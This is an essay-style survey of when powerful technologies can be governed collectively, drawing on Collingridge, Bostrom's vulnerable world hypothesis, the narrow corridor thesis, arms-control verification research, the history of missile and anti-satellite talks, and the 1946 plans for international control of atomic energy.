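# The governability window: when advanced technologies can be collectively governed

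## What makes a technology too hard or too easy to control

The governability window is the range of conditions in which people can govern a powerful technology together and still hold those who govern it to account. A technology falls below this range, and is too hard to control, when so many people or states can get hold of it that no acceptable rule would prevent grave harm. It is above the range, and too easy to control, if nobody can check or replace the people who control it. Philosophers, economists and scholars of technology have approached this idea under other names. The term can also refer to a period, such as the years in which a treaty is still feasible.

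A technology's governability is the degree to which its development and use will follow rules that a group of people or states has agreed on. It depends on the surrounding world as well as on the technology. For example, a weapon that requires a rare metal is easier to govern if only a few countries mine the metal than if every country does.

### Controlling a technology and controlling people

How easily a technology can be controlled is separate from how much control it gives its owner over other people, though discussions of "control" often confuse the two. If a student could brew a deadly pathogen from ordinary supplies, governments would find the pathogen almost impossible to control, but the student could use it only to kill people, not to rule them. A camera network that covers a whole population is easy to control, in the sense that one authority can run it or switch it off, and it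 gives that authority a great deal of power over everyone else. Nuclear weapons fall in between. They are hard enough to make that states can restrict them, and they give the states that have them leverage over those that don't.

The distinction between controlling a technology and controlling the power it confers matters because success at the first can make that power more dangerous. If a rule limits a technology to three owners, those three have whatever advantage the technology brings.

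### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why control fails is about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that regulators can change a technology easily only while it is new, when they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the harm is visible, the technology has often become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Adam Thierer, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

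*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the Collingridge dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have built it into products, deployed it and scaled it up. But that process also entrenches the technology, because other technologies come to depend on it and changing one means changing many. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct.

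The dilemma concerns only when to act. Even regulators who knew every effect of a technology on the day of its invention might be unable to control it if it required nothing scarce. The dilemma also leaves out who ends up holding the controls. A ministry that steps in at the right moment may acquire powers that nobody can later take back. We therefore also need to know how much control a technology requires and how much a society can safely grant.

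### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much control technology could require. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

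That condition is a description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
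- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

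His main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but in the counterfactual a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough. Szilard would see the danger at once, so he would not face Collingridge's problem of foresight, but seeing the danger would hardly help him. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing if he warned them without giving the reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics, some displaced students would wonder why and work it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

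The remaining option is to remove the ingredients. Metal is indispensable, but a government could ban glass and seize batteries. People would hide some batteries, and old panes would remain for decades. Bostrom expects that many cities would still burn and that the authorities would resort to informant networks, frequent home raids and on-the-spot executions for possession. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

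A more destructive attack can be harder to carry out and still make civilisation vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a full year to make a small bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a vulnerability of civilisation. If they could spend that year making a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, it clearly would count, because only one group would have to succeed.

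Some black balls on his list could cause catastrophe without giving private actors the power to destroy. A technology could make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, so that ordinary fear between governments leads to war. It could reward millions of people for small acts that add up to disaster, as might happen if global warming were several times worse than it is. Or an experiment that everyone thought safe could destroy the world.

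Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world and thinks that two have limited promise. He thinks halting technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little against "easy nukes". He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since for many technologies the few who remained would still be enough to cause a catastrophe. The other two ways are much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

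For policing, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to an officer who can call the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost around $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But policing inside each country does not resolve conflicts between countries, and some governments would refuse to watch their citizens this closely. If a pathogen could kill billions, even one refusal would leave the world exposed. The world would therefore also need a global institution that can compel states. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary, and it might keep an arsenal of its own against anyone who tried to rebuild.

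### Whether the remedy is worse than the risk

Bostrom's critics sometimes overlook his caveats. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents his argument as a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour without settling the matter. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known, but he does note that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government could permanently end political progress because no rival would remain to show a better way.

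His hardest point is that a system of this kind would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be hours or days. He therefore leans towards building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he concedes is a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information the task requires. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

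The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in the 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that anyone who searches for new benefits of governance should search equally hard for new dangers. He also doubts that the world is drifting towards "easy nukes", since he had yet to see a data series in which the harm that small groups can do rises over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong upward trend in the lethality of weapons available to small actors. This is a reasonable argument against alarm, but it weakens the hypothesis less, because a single exceptionally dangerous technology could appear even after a long period with no such trend. Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios make poor guides to policy, and that it is very hard to weigh those that favour more governance against those that favour less. This worry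 seems to apply to arguments of every kind.

 His phrase for this is "bad cases make bad law".

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a panopticon is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop an engineered plague. It is unnecessary because vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also defeat one. It is insufficient because a state that can watch everyone might not use that ability to stop pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. As evidence, he points to farm subsidies, which almost every government pays even though economists have long known they are wasteful. Readers who replied to the essay objected that a black ball is by definition a technology against which masks and vaccines fail, and that Bostrom analyses mass surveillance more than he recommends it. They are right about the definition, but it doesn't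 show that any such technology exists, and it doesn't answer Tabarrok's point that a state able to prevent a disaster may have no incentive to do so.

One reader also argued against relying on antidotes. A defence has to be deployed after it is discovered, and it must work everywhere, all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Other critics ask who would run the system. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that measures taken in the name of humanity could become the practices of a "global security elite" within existing international hierarchies, with dominant interests presented as everyone's. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Totalitarian rule radicalises people, so intense surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to stop.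 His central example is fictional, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the mechanism is plausible but not yet measured.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever, but he wants a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as one possible route. If something like it worked, strong control would conflict less with accountability than others in this debate assume.

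### The narrow corridor

That possibility has some historical support at the level of single countries. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives only where state and society are in balance. Acemoglu explains in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that a society too weak to resist its state ends in despotism, while one that is too strong leaves the state unable to protect its citizens. In Prospect's *James Robinson*, Robinson gives China as an example of a state that dominates society, and Yemen and Lebanon as examples of the reverse. The "shackled leviathan" between these extremes is a state that can govern and that its citizens can restrain.

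In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turn the idea into a formal model. An elite invests in state capacity, such as the ability to tax, and society invests in its capacity to organise. These capacities are useful in themselves and also help their holders compete over who sets policy. Each becomes easier to extend past a threshold, so small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. The state becomes despotic if the elite begins well ahead, as in Prussia, and stays weak if society does, as in Montenegro. If they begin nearly level, as in Switzerland, each keeps investing to match the other.

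Surprisingly, the balanced states end up with the most state capacity, because an elite that already dominates has little reason to build more. Control and accountability can therefore grow together. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) describes the corridor on the book's diagram as widening when both powers increase.

The model also implies that a shock that strengthens the state may move a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it. *Shackled Leviathan Keeps Roaming, Growing*, a critical review from the Cato Institute, points out that on this account, staying in the corridor requires the state's power to keep growing to meet popular demands and social power to keep growing to restrain it.

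Applying this theory to world governance requires some caution, because it describes contests within countries, often over centuries, between a state and a society that can strike, protest or vote. A global inspectorate would face no comparable world society, and a new technology can increase the need for control much faster than citizens can organise.

### The window as an inequality

A simple inequality puts these ideas together. It is an illustration constructed here, and none of the authors above proposes it. For a given technology and a given harm, let R be the least control that prevents the harm, C the control that exists, and T the most control that outsiders can still hold to account. Governance works when

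R ≤ C ≤ T.

If C is below R, there is too little control to prevent the harm. If C is above T, the controllers have escaped their checks. If R is greater than T, no window exists, because every value of C is either below R or above T. Values between T and R fail in both ways, as in the "optimistic" version of "easy nukes", where cities still burn even though the police shoot people for owning batteries.

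The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only their order matters.

| Case | R | C | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuclear weapons, kept from private groups | 3 | 4 | 6 | Governance works |
| "Easy nukes" with ordinary policing | 9 | 4 | 6 | Harm goes unprevented |
| "Easy nukes" with the High-tech Panopticon | 9 | 9 | 6 | Controllers escape their checks |
| "Easy nukes" with the Panopticon and working safeguards | 9 | 9 | 9 | Governance works, barely |

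R is low for ordinary nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce. Governments can guard these materials without watching every household. Energy is cheap by comparison. Nielsen estimates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, while the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states and says experts don't believe any private group has ever had a bomb. He gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit.

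The answer depends on the harm. If the aim is to prevent war between the states that already have nuclear weapons, R is much higher, and C has arguably never reached it. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Some prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz, think the risk was always very low. If they are right, existing restraints were closer to sufficient.

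With "easy nukes", R rises to the level of constant surveillance because the ingredients are everywhere. The dispute over the remedy is then largely about the other variables. Structured transparency is an attempt to raise T, while Hobson and Corry give reasons to think T is low at the planetary scale. Tabarrok's antidotes would lower R. If Ćirković is right about radicalisation, raising C also raises R.

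Measuring all control on a single scale is crude, because a society may tolerate a great deal of one kind, such as locking up uranium, and very little of another, such as filming people in their kitchens. The inequality is still useful for asking which quantity a given event changed.

### Three conditions to test

Three conditions plausibly move these quantities, and history can test each of them.

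Technological maturity here means how far a technology has developed and spread. (Bostrom uses the phrase for a civilisation near the limit of feasible capabilities.) As a technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, more people can misuse it, which raises R, and controls designed for a few users cover a shrinking share of all users, which lowers C. Entrenchment also makes new limits harder to impose. But maturity can help too, because protective technology may lower R, and regulators learn from experience what R is, which Collingridge thought they could not know at the start.

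Coordination capacity is the ability of the relevant actors to agree on limits, check compliance and respond to violations. It raises C, and it can also raise T if the agreement gives several independent parties the power to inspect or refuse. A pact among the controllers alone may lower T. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay agreement for decades, and agreement is harder to reach where inspectors cannot tell permitted uses from prohibited ones or would see too many other secrets.

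Control of a technology is concentrated when few actors hold the materials, equipment, knowledge or infrastructure it needs. Concentration lowers R, because there are fewer places to watch, and makes C easier to raise. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. He also opposes research on laser enrichment of uranium, which could let states make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy. But concentration can also lower T, since the few who hold a scarce input may use it to escape the rules they enforce on others. If that effect is strong, it should be hardest to restrain the owners of the technologies that are easiest to restrict.

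## Ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons

A ballistic missile is a rocket that throws a warhead high into the air and lets it fall on a target. An anti-satellite weapon destroys or disables a satellite, and may itself be a spacecraft. Germany fired ballistic missiles, the V-2s, in the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union led in both technologies throughout the Cold War. The two governments failed to agree on missile limits in 1964 but reached an agreement in 1972. They agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, then repeatedly failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. Both technologies matured over these years, so maturity can open a window for governance as well as close one. Agreement seems to have depended heavily on what an observer could tell by looking at the hardware, and on what else an inspector would have seen.

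### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse the inspections that arms control needs because inspectors would also learn how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state can prove that it isn't cheating if it lets inspectors go wherever they need to.

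In their model, state A watches and state B may arm. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and whether to spend an amount k on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. A can answer with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, B gets a better share in return for not arming, and loses it if A catches B cheating. B keeps the deal when

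δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, and the most that A can offer as a reward. G is what B would gain from having the new weapon, compared with being punished without it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is B's expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is its expected gain from trying to get the weapon.

In an invented example without discounting, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 20. If the weapon is worth 60 to B, the right side is 5, and the deal holds as long as A detects at least one failed attempt in six. If the weapon is worth 120, A must detect at least half of them, so more decisive weapons need better monitoring.

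That gives a minimum for τ. τ also has a maximum, because A learns from inspections where B's forces are and how weak they are, and beyond some point A would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If B can safely allow a detection rate of at most 0.3, the two sides can limit the weapon worth 60 but not the one worth 120.

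This has the same form as the inequality R ≤ C ≤ T, although the ceiling here protects a state from its inspectors rather than a population from its rulers. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. States can also avoid the problem when their own spies and satellites detect enough cheating that they need no inspectors.

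### Battleships, Baghdad and a missile factory

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore required no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspectors could have checked them, as Allied teams had done in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit any. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors exposed this, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

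Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war. This seems too strong, because the United States already wanted Saddam gone and might not have accepted a clean report.

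In one of their Cold War cases, negotiators made the trade-off milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, the officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy hid disorganisation more than strength, and the two sides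 signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but the share that the trade-off caused is unknown.

### Three inspections or seven

The model takes the minimum level of monitoring as given, but governments have to decide what it is. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay about lessons for verifying limits on AI, describes how they did so in the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had long objected that compulsory visits would allow espionage. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

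The figures of three and seven were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. Opponents of a ban could also make the doubt look larger. A bomb exploded inside a big enough underground cavity sends out a weaker signal, and opponents could assume the geology and engineering most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out. The gap between three and seven was not the only obstacle, since the negotiating sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

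Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks are a problem for arms control only because inspections are dangerous, whereas earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main barrier. If inspections posed no security risk, a government could give its hawks as many as they wanted. This argument is persuasive about hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but it doesn't cover those who, as Daley warns, raise the standard of proof to block an agreement.

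### When civilian and military hardware look alike

The severity of the trade-off varies by technology, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why in *Dual Use Deception*. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so the label "dual use" is of little help to a negotiator. Vaynman and Volpe replace it with two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the hardware looks like, whether its makers develop military and civilian versions separately, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert one version into the other. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are hard to tell apart.

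Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. This depends partly on the technology's price. High integration makes each inspection more dangerous for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for banned armed drones also learns about permitted drones, how many more the country could build in wartime, and the trade secrets of its commercial models.

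Vaynman and Volpe then listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They identified 24 technologies and counted 29 episodes, because five of the technologies changed character over time. For each episode they wrote a case study, scored both measures as high or low, and looked for signs that problems of monitoring or secrecy had shaped any negotiations.

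| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Predicted prospects for agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Best | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Modest, with few or restricted inspections | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Modest, with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Worst (the "dead zone") | Drones after 2006 |

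The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached only one arms control agreement on these technologies, covering biological weapons, and it had serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but inspections worked better there because an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. For warships and most other conventional weapons, states either relied on their own intelligence or limited inspectors to particular places and times.

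### How missiles became easier to limit

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The plan required each side to declare the factories that made its missiles and space rockets, announce every launch, and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand. These checks were needed because either side could otherwise have stockpiled space rockets and turned them into missiles. An American intelligence estimate of 1962 had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme, but found that the space and missile programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities".

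The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept their own plan, because some of the inspections might have exposed details of American warheads.

Over the next few years, space rockets and ballistic missiles became less alike. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier payloads, and crews still prepared them for days on open launch pads at well-known sites. The military needed missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so it moved them into hardened silos in remote areas. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell Soviet space rockets from Soviet missiles. Integration stayed low because long-range rockets were expensive and had only two uses, carrying warheads and launching payloads into space.

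The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at just over 1,050 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for launchers on submarines (Cameron, 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

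The negotiators limited launchers because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not missiles. Each side could still put more warheads on each missile, and the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 independently targeted warheads by the time the agreement expired. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early theorist of arms control, complained in 1985 that the superpowers had argued over numbers of weapons while the race moved to accuracy, speed and warheads. The governability window had opened for launchers, but the superpowers continued to compete on the rest of the technology.

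### How space became harder to limit

Early satellites were rare, costly and each built for one purpose. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify the type of a Soviet spacecraft from public information, such as its orbit and radio signals. Many spy satellites were recognizable by their orbits over the poles, which brought new territory into view on every pass.

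The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit without providing for inspections. American officials had considered inspecting launches but decided their own intelligence would be enough. They also feared the Soviet Union would ask to inspect launches of American spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as strong support for their theory, but their case study contains another reason for the treaty's success. Missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites could, so neither side had much to gain by cheating.

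In the 1970s, crews began to live on space stations, and civilian spacecraft became capable of more kinds of manoeuvres near other objects. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armies came to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and communication, and companies began to sell satellite services to shipping and other industries. These changes increased both the need for inspectors and the number of things they might discover.

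These problems came up in each attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons:

- In 1978–79 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. They in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons.
- In 1981–82 the Soviet Union proposed new limits on weapons in space, and the United States rejected them. Vaynman and Volpe list this among the failed negotiations, though it seems to have involved little actual bargaining. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that giving Soviet inspectors access to American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk".
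- In 1987–89 American officials stressed that a ban would need on-site inspections, but they would not accept the risks of admitting inspectors.

As they matured, missiles therefore became more specialised for war and less like space rockets, while spacecraft became able to do more jobs for more customers. If this explanation is right, a technology's age is a poor guide to whether states can govern it, and a better guide is whether the needs of its military and civilian users are diverging.

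### Technology or politics?

The dataset warrants caution because Vaynman and Volpe scored it themselves, already knowing which negotiations had failed. They published their codebook, but it has no fixed formula for combining a technology's attributes into a single score. They also chose where to divide each technology's history. Rockets and spacecraft both change category in 1970, which puts the failed missile freeze and the successful space treaty before the change and SALT and the anti-satellite talks after it. The intelligence estimates of 1962 and 1971 are better evidence than the scores because their writers had no theory of arms control to defend.

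The predictions are also rather easy to satisfy. Where prospects are "modest", either success or failure can fit, and "The governability window" counts the failed missile freeze as strong support. It also counts the biological weapons treaty as support because the treaty was hard to verify, even though it is an agreement inside the dead zone. It classifies five of the 29 episodes as neutral and none as contrary.

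Vaynman's two co-written works differ on what made SALT possible. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets happened independently and removed the dual-use problem. Satellites alone can't explain SALT, since the United States was already using them to watch Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s. But a silo in a remote part of Siberia helps a treaty only if the other side can see it, so SALT probably depended on both the satellites and the change in the rockets.

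Politics also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into second place, but by the end of the decade it was approaching parity with the United States. Cameron adds that the backlash against the Vietnam War made it hard for President Nixon to fund new weapons. His missile defence programme survived a 1969 Senate vote by one vote. The talks then stalled over what to limit, and the White House hurried them after late 1970 because it needed a success. Distinguishable missiles made an agreement easier to check, but they don't explain why Nixon wanted one at that time.

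Bad relations can't explain why the superpowers reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, and this contrast is the best reply to a purely political account. They signed a second SALT agreement in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. In the late 1980s, when relations were much warmer, they accepted elaborate inspections for missiles but still failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

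Different goals might explain why the United States and the Soviet Union limited ballistic missiles but not anti-satellite weapons. From 1983 the Reagan administration was pursuing missile defences that could be based partly in space, so it had reasons to avoid limits on weapons there whether or not anyone could verify them. Officials' stated worries about verification may also have been insincere at times. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. The Carter administration's doubts are harder to dismiss, because its official policy was to seek a verifiable ban and its senior officials still concluded that checking one would be extremely difficult.

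The dataset also leaves out components such as microprocessors and engines, and means of production such as industrial machinery. Vaynman and Volpe explain that most of these would fall in the dead zone and make the theory look stronger than it is, because states have seldom had any reason to limit them. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it means the results provide little evidence on whether states could control a weapon in the dead zone by controlling a scarce part it needs.

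### The limits in 2026

Most of the missile limits are no longer in force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

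This happened because the two governments lost the willingness to cooperate, not because of the missiles themselves. They could still check an agreement, since silos are as easy to recognise as they were in 1972 and satellites are much better.

The technology may also become less favourable to governance. In some countries, the makers of missiles and space rockets work more closely together than their American and Soviet predecessors did. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, which were once a clear sign of a military missile, and Iran has tested solid-fuelled rockets that could serve either purpose. Observers can still tell space launches from missile launches, and turning a space rocket into a long-range missile would take a lot of work.

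The 1967 Outer Space Treaty remains in force, but no treaty prohibits states from building anti-satellite weapons. Civilian spacecraft have become even harder to tell from weapons. A British-led mission launched in 2018 tested a harpoon and a net for removing debris from orbit, and either could in principle disable a working satellite.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the dead zone states should try to limit behaviour instead of possession. The United States took such a step in 2022, when it pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. These tests scatter debris that other countries can track, so they can check compliance without looking inside a spacecraft. But the pledge leaves the missiles in place, and it doesn't apply to a spacecraft that quietly moves alongside a satellite and stays there.

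## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, offered to give them up eventually if an international authority first took control of the world's uranium. It had tested its first bomb less than a year earlier. The United Nations debated the offer without reaching agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

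The plan began when a committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to study possible controls. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

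### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously gave up the idea of a treaty that would outlaw the bomb and rely on inspectors for enforcement. They had started from that idea, and most people who had thought about the problem expected such a treaty.

The first difficulty with inspection was that peaceful and military atomic work are identical through most of their stages. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium, so an inspector has to judge what its owner intends. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked.

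The consultants doubted that able people would become inspectors, a job they compared to serving in the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, as long as nations ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

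### An authority that owns the uranium

The physics was more encouraging. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. The consultants said that protection would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom described a similar scenario, "easy nukes", about seventy years later.

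The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work and running small research reactors and some power stations.

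This would make an inspector's job much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. Military and civilian reactors would still look alike, but a national plutonium reactor would be illegal for either purpose. Inspectors could therefore identify a violation by who owned the facility, without having to distinguish military from civilian use.

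A country might still seize the plants on its own soil, and the Authority would have at most a token guard. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one country seized its plants, the others would have similar facilities to respond with.

Atomic energy was young enough for Collingridge's problem of foresight to apply, but Barnard and colleagues thought they knew enough to design controls for the next decade or two. They were right about uranium, since even the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, needs a fission explosion to set it off. They were less successful in separating safe work from dangerous work. Their "safe" power stations were to run on "denatured" material, which they believed nobody could use in a bomb without a major technical effort. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode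 might teach about later technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but made two important changes.

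The first concerned punishment, about which the consultants had written little. Baruch wanted penalties that were "immediate, swift, and sure" and that no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block sanctions in the Security Council. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

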